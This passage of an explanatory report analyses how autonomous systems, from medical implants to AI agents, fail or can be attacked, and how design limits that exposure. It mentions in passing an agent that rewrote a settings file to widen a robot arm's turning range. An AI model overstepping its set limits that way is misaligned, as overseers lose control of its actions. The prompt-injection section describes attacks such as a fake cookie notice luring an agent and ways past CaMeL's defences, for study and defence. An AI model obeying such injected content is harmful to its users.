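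Attackers use scans too, so an owner can no longer count on an AI system staying unnoticed because it is small or new. In 2018, DeMarinis and colleagues set up a computer to record connections to the robot software's port, and the only scan it recorded was their own. The SANS Internet Storm Center (2026) describes two weeks of logs from a small web server that ran no AI software. Someone was systematically searching that server for MCP servers, the settings files of AI assistants and open language models.

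### What tests and scans add to a count

A scan can find openings that an analyst working only from a system's intended design would miss, because people may not install the system as its designer intended. Ollama's ordinary installation accepts connections only from the same computer, but the standard instructions for its official container, a ready-made software package, open it to outside connections. OpenClaw's designers also meant its control program for local use, but *ASTELD* reports that configuration mistakes, cloud hosting and users' choices often expose it to the internet.

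An attack test can show whether two safeguards fail on the same attacks. Suppose a model follows 1% of hostile messages and a detector misses 10% of them. If the failures are independent, one message in 1,000 gets past both, and 100 independent tries have a 9.5% chance of at least one success. If the detector misses every message that the model follows, 1% of messages get past both, and the chance rises to 63%.

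A test in which every attack fails does not prove that a defence works. As Nasr and colleagues put it, an evaluation can at best fail to show that the defence is broken. If 300 independent attacks all fail, we can be 95% confident only that the success rate is below about 1%, and an attacker with a 1% success rate would probably succeed within 100 tries. This limit also applies only to attacks like those in the test.

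Prompt-injection tests and scans also reveal little about failures to act, because they measure what outsiders can do. A scan can find an open server without showing which devices would stop working if that server went down. An agent can resist every hostile message and still be useless to its owner during an outage. Disconnecting each service in turn could reveal such dependencies, but only in a system that is already built.

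Before there is a device to attack or an address to scan, a designer can still attack a language model on its own or scan for similar products. But the attacks' success rate may change when the model gets new tools, and a rival product may have different openings. Neither result would show whether a new implant's decision-making should run on the device or on a server. The designer has to make that choice at this stage, when a count from the drawings is already available. By the time a prototype is ready for testing, moving the decision-making into the implant could mean replacing its chip, battery and casing.

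## How can designers reduce exposure?

Designers can usually reduce exposure most by removing an outside service that the machine can't work without. Other measures remove fewer single points of failure, or prevent the machine from failing to act but add ways for it to act wrongly. The table applies five measures separately to the hypothetical medicine device, which originally releases a dose on orders from an outside chain of a server, a login system, a router and a relay.

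| Change | Failure to act | Wrongful action | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | {6, 0} | {5, 0} | None |
| Remove the chain and decide inside the device | {3, 0} | {2, 0} | No remote updates or monitoring |
| Keep the chain and add a local fallback | {2, 4} | {6, 0} | One more part that can release medicine wrongly |
| Add a fallback with a spare | {2, 0, 4} | {7, 0} | Two more such parts, plus space and power |
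| Add a mobile network alongside the router | {5, 1} | {6, 0} | One more link where someone can forge an order |
| Sign the commands | {6, 0} | {3, 0} | Keys to protect and replace |

### Removing a required service

Removing the chain takes out four parts and adds one, the local unit that now makes the decision. Robertson and colleagues describe this as eliminating a design requirement, such as a mandatory internet connection. The designer therefore has to ask which functions need the connection. A defibrillator may need it to send reports to a clinic, but not to deliver a shock.

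A connection that only sends reports out adds nothing to either count, as long as attackers cannot send commands in through it, as they did with the Jeep. Designers can ensure this by using a transmitter with no receiver.

The drawback is that a small computer inside the device has to do the work of a large one outside it. This uses more of the device's battery and may lead to worse decisions. Neither count measures accuracy, so the designer has to test it separately.

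### A local fallback

If the outside service does something the device can't do as well alone, the designer can keep the service and add a simpler local substitute. For example, when an automated insulin pump loses the signal from its glucose sensor, it returns to a preprogrammed rate. This controls the patient's blood sugar less well, but the patient still gets insulin. An analyst should count the two service levels separately, because the sensor is a single point of failure for automatic adjustment but not for the basic insulin supply.

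A fallback brings its own dangers. It can act wrongly, which is why the wrongful-action count in the table rises from five to six. An attacker may also be able to trigger it by jamming the link, and has a reason to do so if the fallback has weaker checks than normal operation. A fallback may also sit unused for years, so nobody notices that it is broken until it is needed. Regular automatic tests reduce this last danger but use some power.

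### Interchangeable sources

A machine that can draw on several sources of power or data doesn't depend on any one of them. The capsule is a good candidate for a second power source, since nobody can replace its battery after the patient has swallowed the capsule. Robertson and colleagues suggest inductive power, in which a coil outside the body creates a changing magnetic field and a coil inside the capsule turns it into current. The clinic can keep spares of the equipment outside the body.

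Replacing the capsule's battery with a coil doesn't lower E1 by itself, because the coil is also a single point of failure. The doctor-controlled capsule stays at 13. The same paper also suggests sending the commands by varying the power signal. The coil then replaces the capsule's radio receiver as well as its battery, and the clinic's power equipment, which has a spare, replaces the clinic's radio transmitter. This lowers E1 to 11.

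But the patient would have to stay near the outside coil, or wear it, for as long as the capsule records images, typically about 8 to 12 hours. The power also varies as the capsule turns, because the coil inside it picks up less energy when badly aligned with the field. A small battery next to the inside coil would cover the gaps if there were room for it.

Sources are interchangeable only if they fit the same connection. A published standard for a plug or a message format lets another supplier's part take over, while a proprietary one leaves the user with a single supplier. The sources also have to fail independently. Two mobile networks may share a mast or an electricity supply, in which case counting them as two sources overstates the protection they provide.

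### Spare parts

Spares help most where one part appears in many combinations. Robertson and colleagues note that a designer can eliminate a pair from E2 by duplicating only one of its members. The simplified defibrillator has two leads and fails if both break. Adding a third lead changes its exposure from {3, 1} to {3, 0, 1}, which removes the only pair from E2. Duplicating both original leads gives {3, 0, 0, 1}, but Robertson and colleagues consider the extra spare wasted.

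That is correct if the aim is to bring E2 to zero. The fourth lead still adds some protection, because four leads have to break instead of three, but it would rarely be the best use of the space in a patient's chest while three single points of failure remain.

Which member of a pair to duplicate matters more in larger systems. The medicine device with a local fallback has four pairs in E2, each made up of the local unit and one outside part. Duplicating only the local unit gives the same count, {2, 0, 4}, as duplicating all four outside parts, and it requires one spare instead of four. In general, the designer looks for the smallest group of parts that includes at least one member of every pair, called a minimum vertex cover.

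Neither option helps with the battery or the actuator, and a failure in either can still prevent a dose. A spare also adds a part that can release medicine wrongly, and a spare with the same software may fail at the same time as the original.

### Signed commands

Signing commands removes opportunities for forgery without removing any part of the system. The server calculates a digital signature from the command and a private key that only the server holds. The device checks the signature with a matching public key, which can verify signatures but can't create them. If anyone has changed the command in transit, the check fails and the device ignores the command.

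The router and the relay can still block a command, so the count of failures to act stays at {6, 0}. They can no longer forge one, so the count of wrongful actions falls from {5, 0} to {3, 0}. The three remaining single points of failure for wrongful actions are the server, which holds the key; the login system, which controls who can make the server sign; and the actuator, which can stick open.

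In these figures, the signature check is part of the actuator's electronics. If the check is a separate part, it can block valid commands when it breaks, which raises the first count to {7, 0}. If it breaks by accepting everything, the router and the relay can forge commands again, which adds two pairs to the second count and makes it {3, 2}.

A signature also doesn't show when the server sent the command. Someone who controls the relay could record a genuine command and send it again the next day, or hold it back for six hours, so the count for a dose at the wrong time would still be {5, 0}. A number that increases with each command prevents repeats, and an expiry time prevents long delays, but the device then needs a reliable memory and a clock.

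The main drawback is the need to manage keys. If the manufacturer loses the private key, no one can send a valid command to any device. If every device contains the same secret key, as the Unitree robots did, anyone who extracts it from one device can command the rest. The public-key method avoids this second problem because a stolen device contains no key that can sign commands. Emergencies are harder to handle. A doctor in an unfamiliar hospital may need to control an implant without the usual login, but an attacker could also exploit any override created for that doctor.

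A valid signature also doesn't prove that a command is right. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) similarly notes that a valid credential may let an AI agent into a system without establishing which actions it is allowed to take there. Signing would not have fixed the flaws in the Kia and Subaru portals, because the manufacturers' own servers sent the commands.

Signing therefore works best with a local check. If the local unit must also approve each dose, and the actuator's electronics verify the signature, the count for wrongful actions falls to {1, 2}. The two pairs are the local unit with the server and the local unit with the login system. If the local unit verifies the signature instead, the count is {1, 4}, the same as without signing, because an attacker who has corrupted the local unit has also disabled the check.

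### Narrowing what the machine may decide

Narrowing a machine's range of decisions removes wrongful actions altogether, instead of making them harder to cause. Robertson and colleagues make this one of the designer's two duties, and require the designer to demonstrate that the machine decides much as an ethical person would in the same setting.

In the paper, the designer first describes how complex the machine's task and surroundings are, using ALFUS (Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems), a framework that also rates the machine's independence from people. The designer then works through eleven questions about both designer and machine, such as whether a person can specify in advance the conditions under which an action helps, and whether the machine can predict how each available action would harm each person affected. If the answers are no, the designer reduces the machine's autonomy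 and tries again.

The capsule passes more easily than most machines would because it can only stop or release medicine. The paper concludes that designers can probably build an ethical check into it without reducing the proposed autonomy. For a general household robot, the same questions would rule out almost everything. With this measure, a machine loses the usefulness of whatever the designer takes away.

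The standard is also vague. The paper cites the parable of the good Samaritan, in which people with the same background and beliefs interpreted their duty very differently, so "an ethical human" doesn't specify a single decision. One of the eleven questions is whether it would be enough for a robot to be right 90% of the time, but the paper doesn't set a required accuracy. And the ethical check it borrows from Dennis, Fisher and Winfield had worked in a very simple case, keeping a person from falling into a hole.

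Limits in hardware are easier to demonstrate than limits in software. A designer can measure a reservoir to show that it holds no more than one safe dose. A limit in a settings file offers no protection if the machine can rewrite the file, as the agent did when it reduced the robot arm's turning range.

A good ethical check may be too complex to run inside a capsule, so a designer might run it on a remote server. Robertson and colleagues object that this would expose the check to malicious people whom the designer can't control. Signing the messages partly answers this objection. Suppose the medicine device requires signed messages from two servers with separate login systems, one that recommends a dose and one that checks it. An attacker who controls only the network can't forge either message. The count of wrongful actions is then {1, 4}, the same as with an unsigned recommendation and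 a local check.

The count of failures to act, however, is {8, 0}, because both servers, both login systems, the router, the relay, the battery and the actuator have to work. A remote check can protect the patient from a forged dose, but it makes a missed dose more likely. The check also loses most of its value if one company runs both servers and one employee's password opens them.

### Keeping untrusted text away from the power to act

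Signing doesn't solve the problem for AI agents, because people often want them to read material from strangers. In tests, adapted attacks have broken most defences that rely on the model or a detector to recognise hostile text. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) therefore assumes that the model may obey an injection and limits what can happen next. Once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger an action with harmful side effects.

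"Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections" describes six designs. In the strictest, the agent only chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results of those actions. A customer-service agent of this kind can send a customer the link to their last order, but it can't read a web page.

A looser design lets the agent read tool results, but only after it commits to a plan. If a user asks the agent to send today's schedule to their boss, the agent plans to read the calendar and then email the boss. An injection in a calendar entry can't add another recipient, but it can still change what the email says.

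Another design gives each document to a separate model that has no tools. When an agent collects a month's invoices, for example, each model can answer only yes or no when asked whether its file is an invoice. Instructions in a malicious file can still get it counted as an invoice, but they can't make the agent send other files to an attacker.

All six designs give up generality. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current kinds of language model.

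#### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, is the best-known design of this kind. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains its three parts. A privileged model reads the user's request, but no outside material, and writes a short program to carry it out. A quarantined model reads the emails and web pages and extracts facts from them, such as an address, but can't use any tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.

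The interpreter labels every value with its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, it checks those labels against a rule. A rule might refuse a payment if the account number came from an email, however persuasive the email was.

The interpreter passes the stricter test for a barrier in an exposure count because it doesn't respond to the attacker's wording. An inbox that could previously cause a wrong payment by itself can now do so only if the interpreter or its rules also fail. For that harm, the inbox moves from E1 to E2.

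#### How much usefulness is lost?

CaMeL's designers reported that it completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Later reruns found larger drops in task completion. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports running CaMeL three times on each of the benchmark's 16 banking tasks, with each of two models. When CaMeL's rules were switched on, the share of runs completed fell from 67% to 37.5% with one model and from 71% to 37.5% with the other. No attacks succeeded in the runs completed with the rules on.

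*SecureClaw* (2026) reports a similar pattern for an adapted version of CaMeL on the full benchmark. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. The paper's proposed system completed 59.

Both reruns come from people who were presenting a rival design, and the sample of 16 tasks is small, so the margin of error on the 37.5% is about 27 percentage points. Some loss is still to be expected, because three of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and act on its contents. A rule against acting on untrusted text blocks those tasks along with the attack.

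Garby and colleagues let their agent mark chosen data as trusted when it writes its program, before it has read anything. Without attacks, the agent completed 65% to 75% of runs, depending on the model. When attacked, it resisted in all but two of 1,296 runs. In both failures, the user had told the agent to pay whatever a text file instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Rules about where data came from can't catch this, because the false instruction came from the file the user had named.

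Developers also have to specify what each tool's output will look like, because the privileged model writes its program before any tool has returned anything. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several agents working together, reports having to add this information to every tool description to get reasonable results. It describes this as a modest, one-time task for a given set of tools.

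The loss is greater where the agent can't predict what it will find. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) applied the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planner has to write every branch of the plan without seeing the screen, so the average plan ran to 213 lines of code. On 109 tasks that an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do without the protection, the protected version succeeded 28% of the time on one try. Counting the best of five tries raised this to 57%, but in practice that requires some way to recognise the best one. The models also processed 1.88 times as much text with the protection.

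*Environment Steering* (2026), whose design also controls where data may flow, reports that average task success across five models on AgentDojo rose by 12.7% while attack success fell by 23.7%. Task success may have risen because an agent that ignores an attack is more likely to finish its task. For one strong model, Kimi K2.5, the rules stopped every attack but also blocked some safe actions.

#### What gets past these designs

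CaMeL's labels can miss secret information. Garby and colleagues describe a program that first records an account holder as "rich", then changes the record to "not rich" unless the balance is above a threshold. When the balance is above it, the program skips the change, so CaMeL never marks the record as secret, even though the record now reveals that the balance is above the threshold. The program then sends an email only if the record is still "rich", so the email leaks that fact.

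The rules also apply to one tool call at a time. Nikolaou and colleagues point out that CaMeL has no natural way to enforce a rule such as "close every incident ticket you open", which an agent breaks by failing to act. CaMeL also detects a missing approval only when the program reaches the step that needs it. Their extension, CaMeLoT, checks the whole program before it runs, though it simplifies loops and so may reject some safe programs.

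False information can still influence which of the actions in its plan an agent takes. In tests by Foerster and colleagues, a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement led the agent to click through to an attacker's site, because its plan included closing cookie notices.

Copying only part of a defense may give no protection. *INFUSE* (2026) reduced CaMeL's idea to a gate that checked an agent's commands, and measured no security gain. The result applies to that adaptation, not the full CaMeL system, but a designer who borrows one component needs to test it again.

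#### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simpler rule that needs no special interpreter. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- it processes untrustworthy input
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change things or communicate with the outside.

An attacker can steal email through an agent only if a hostile message reaches the agent and the agent can both read the private inbox and send its contents out. Removing any one of these three conditions stops the theft. An email assistant could read only messages from trusted senders, work without private data, or send messages only to trusted recipients. If a task needs all three conditions, Meta requires supervision, such as a person's approval.

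The programmer Simon Willison, whose earlier work inspired the rule, objected that an agent with the first and third properties can do harm even without private data. One example is an agent that reads strangers' emails and moves a robot arm, unless the designer counts the arm as a sensitive system. Meta warns that the rule doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes, and that a design can satisfy it and still fail if a user approves a warning without reading it.

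### What a disconnected device gives up

Removing the connection is the strongest measure, but it also has the most serious drawback. The manufacturer of a disconnected device can't remotely repair its software, notice failures, or disable a dangerous function in every unit at once. The device has fewer weaknesses, but each one may remain for the life of the device.

In August 2017, the US Food and Drug Administration announced a software update for about 465,000 Abbott pacemakers in the United States, to fix a flaw that could let someone nearby send commands to the device. Patients had to visit a clinic for the update, which took about three minutes. Based on earlier updates, Abbott put the chance of a complete loss of function at 0.003%, or about 14 devices if every patient had the update.

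A doctor deciding whether to update a patient's pacemaker had to weigh that small chance against the chance of an attack, and nobody had reported one. An exposure count can't settle this decision because it leaves out both likelihoods.

Remote updates would have reached more patients sooner, but they can also cause harm. In 2020, attackers inserted malicious code into an update for SolarWinds' network software. The company signed the update as usual, and up to 18,000 customers installed it. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, with no attacker involved. In an exposure count for wrongful actions, the manufacturer's update system is a single point of failure shared by every device.

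Designers can keep some benefits of a connection without all of its exposure. An implant can transmit reports, so that doctors notice a failing battery, but receive nothing. Or it can accept updates only through a programmer's wand held against the patient's chest, which keeps distant attackers out but requires a visit. It can also keep the old program in memory and return to it if the new one fails its tests. A manufacturer that updates a few hundred devices first may find a faulty update before it reaches the rest, though patients updated later keep the old flaw for longer.

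The right balance depends on the device. A simple implant with a small, well-tested program needs updates less than an AI agent whose model and tools change every few months. If attackers are already using a flaw, updating slowly may be more dangerous than having an update channel.

### What the law requires

Several laws now require some of these measures. None of those in the table sets a limit on exposure.

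| Law | Applies from | Requirements that affect exposure |
|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | 11 September 2026 for reporting, 11 December 2027 for product design | Limit the attack surface, protect commands from tampering, provide security updates |
| EU Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 | Connections must not create hazards, and control systems must withstand foreseeable malicious attempts |
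| EU AI Act, Article 15 | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity for high-risk AI |
| US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, section 524B | 29 March 2023 | A plan for handling flaws, updates, and a list of software components |
| UN Regulation 155 | In the EU, July 2022 for new vehicle types and July 2024 for all new vehicles | Management of cyber risks throughout a vehicle's life |

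The Cyber Resilience Act covers most products with a data connection, including consumer robots, but excludes medical devices and vehicles that have their own EU rules. Since September 2026, manufacturers have had to give a first warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. From December 2027, they must generally provide security updates for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter.

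The Machinery Regulation comes closest to addressing the Wollongong group's concern about outside connections. It requires that a failed wireless link not lead to a hazardous situation, and that a machine with self-evolving behaviour not act beyond its defined task and movement space. The second requirement resembles the narrowing of scope in the 2019 paper, but it doesn't address whether the machine's decisions match those of an ethical person.

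Article 15 of the AI Act mentions backup systems as one way to achieve robustness, and requires measures against inputs designed to make a model err. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, and to August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

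The US rules apply to medical devices that contain software and can connect to the internet. The FDA interprets this to include devices with Bluetooth, USB ports or inductive communication, so a capsule that received commands through a power coil would probably be covered. In its guidance, the FDA also accepts part of the Wollongong argument. It recommends judging security risks by how easily someone could exploit a flaw, because past data can't provide the probability of an attack.

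UN Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to assess risks, monitor attacks and respond to them. Its list of protective measures includes verifying that messages the vehicle receives are authentic, which signed commands would make possible. The United States doesn't apply the regulation, so it didn't govern the robotaxis in San Francisco.

All of these laws rely on terms such as "appropriate" or on the manufacturer's own risk assessment, and none requires E1 or E2 to be zero. The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, comes closest. It requires manufacturers of programmable devices to have means in place to eliminate or reduce the risks from a single fault "as far as possible". This addresses the same failures as E1, but it allows a single point of failure to remain if removing it isn't feasible.

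None of the laws in the table compares an autonomous system's exposure with that of a non-autonomous one, though some related rules make other comparisons. Manufacturers can bring many medical devices to the US market by showing that they are as safe and effective as a similar device already on sale, which may or may not be autonomous. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, bases the collisions a car should avoid on those a competent and careful human driver would avoid. This compares only driving performance, so a car could pass even if it had more single points of failure than a car with a human driver.
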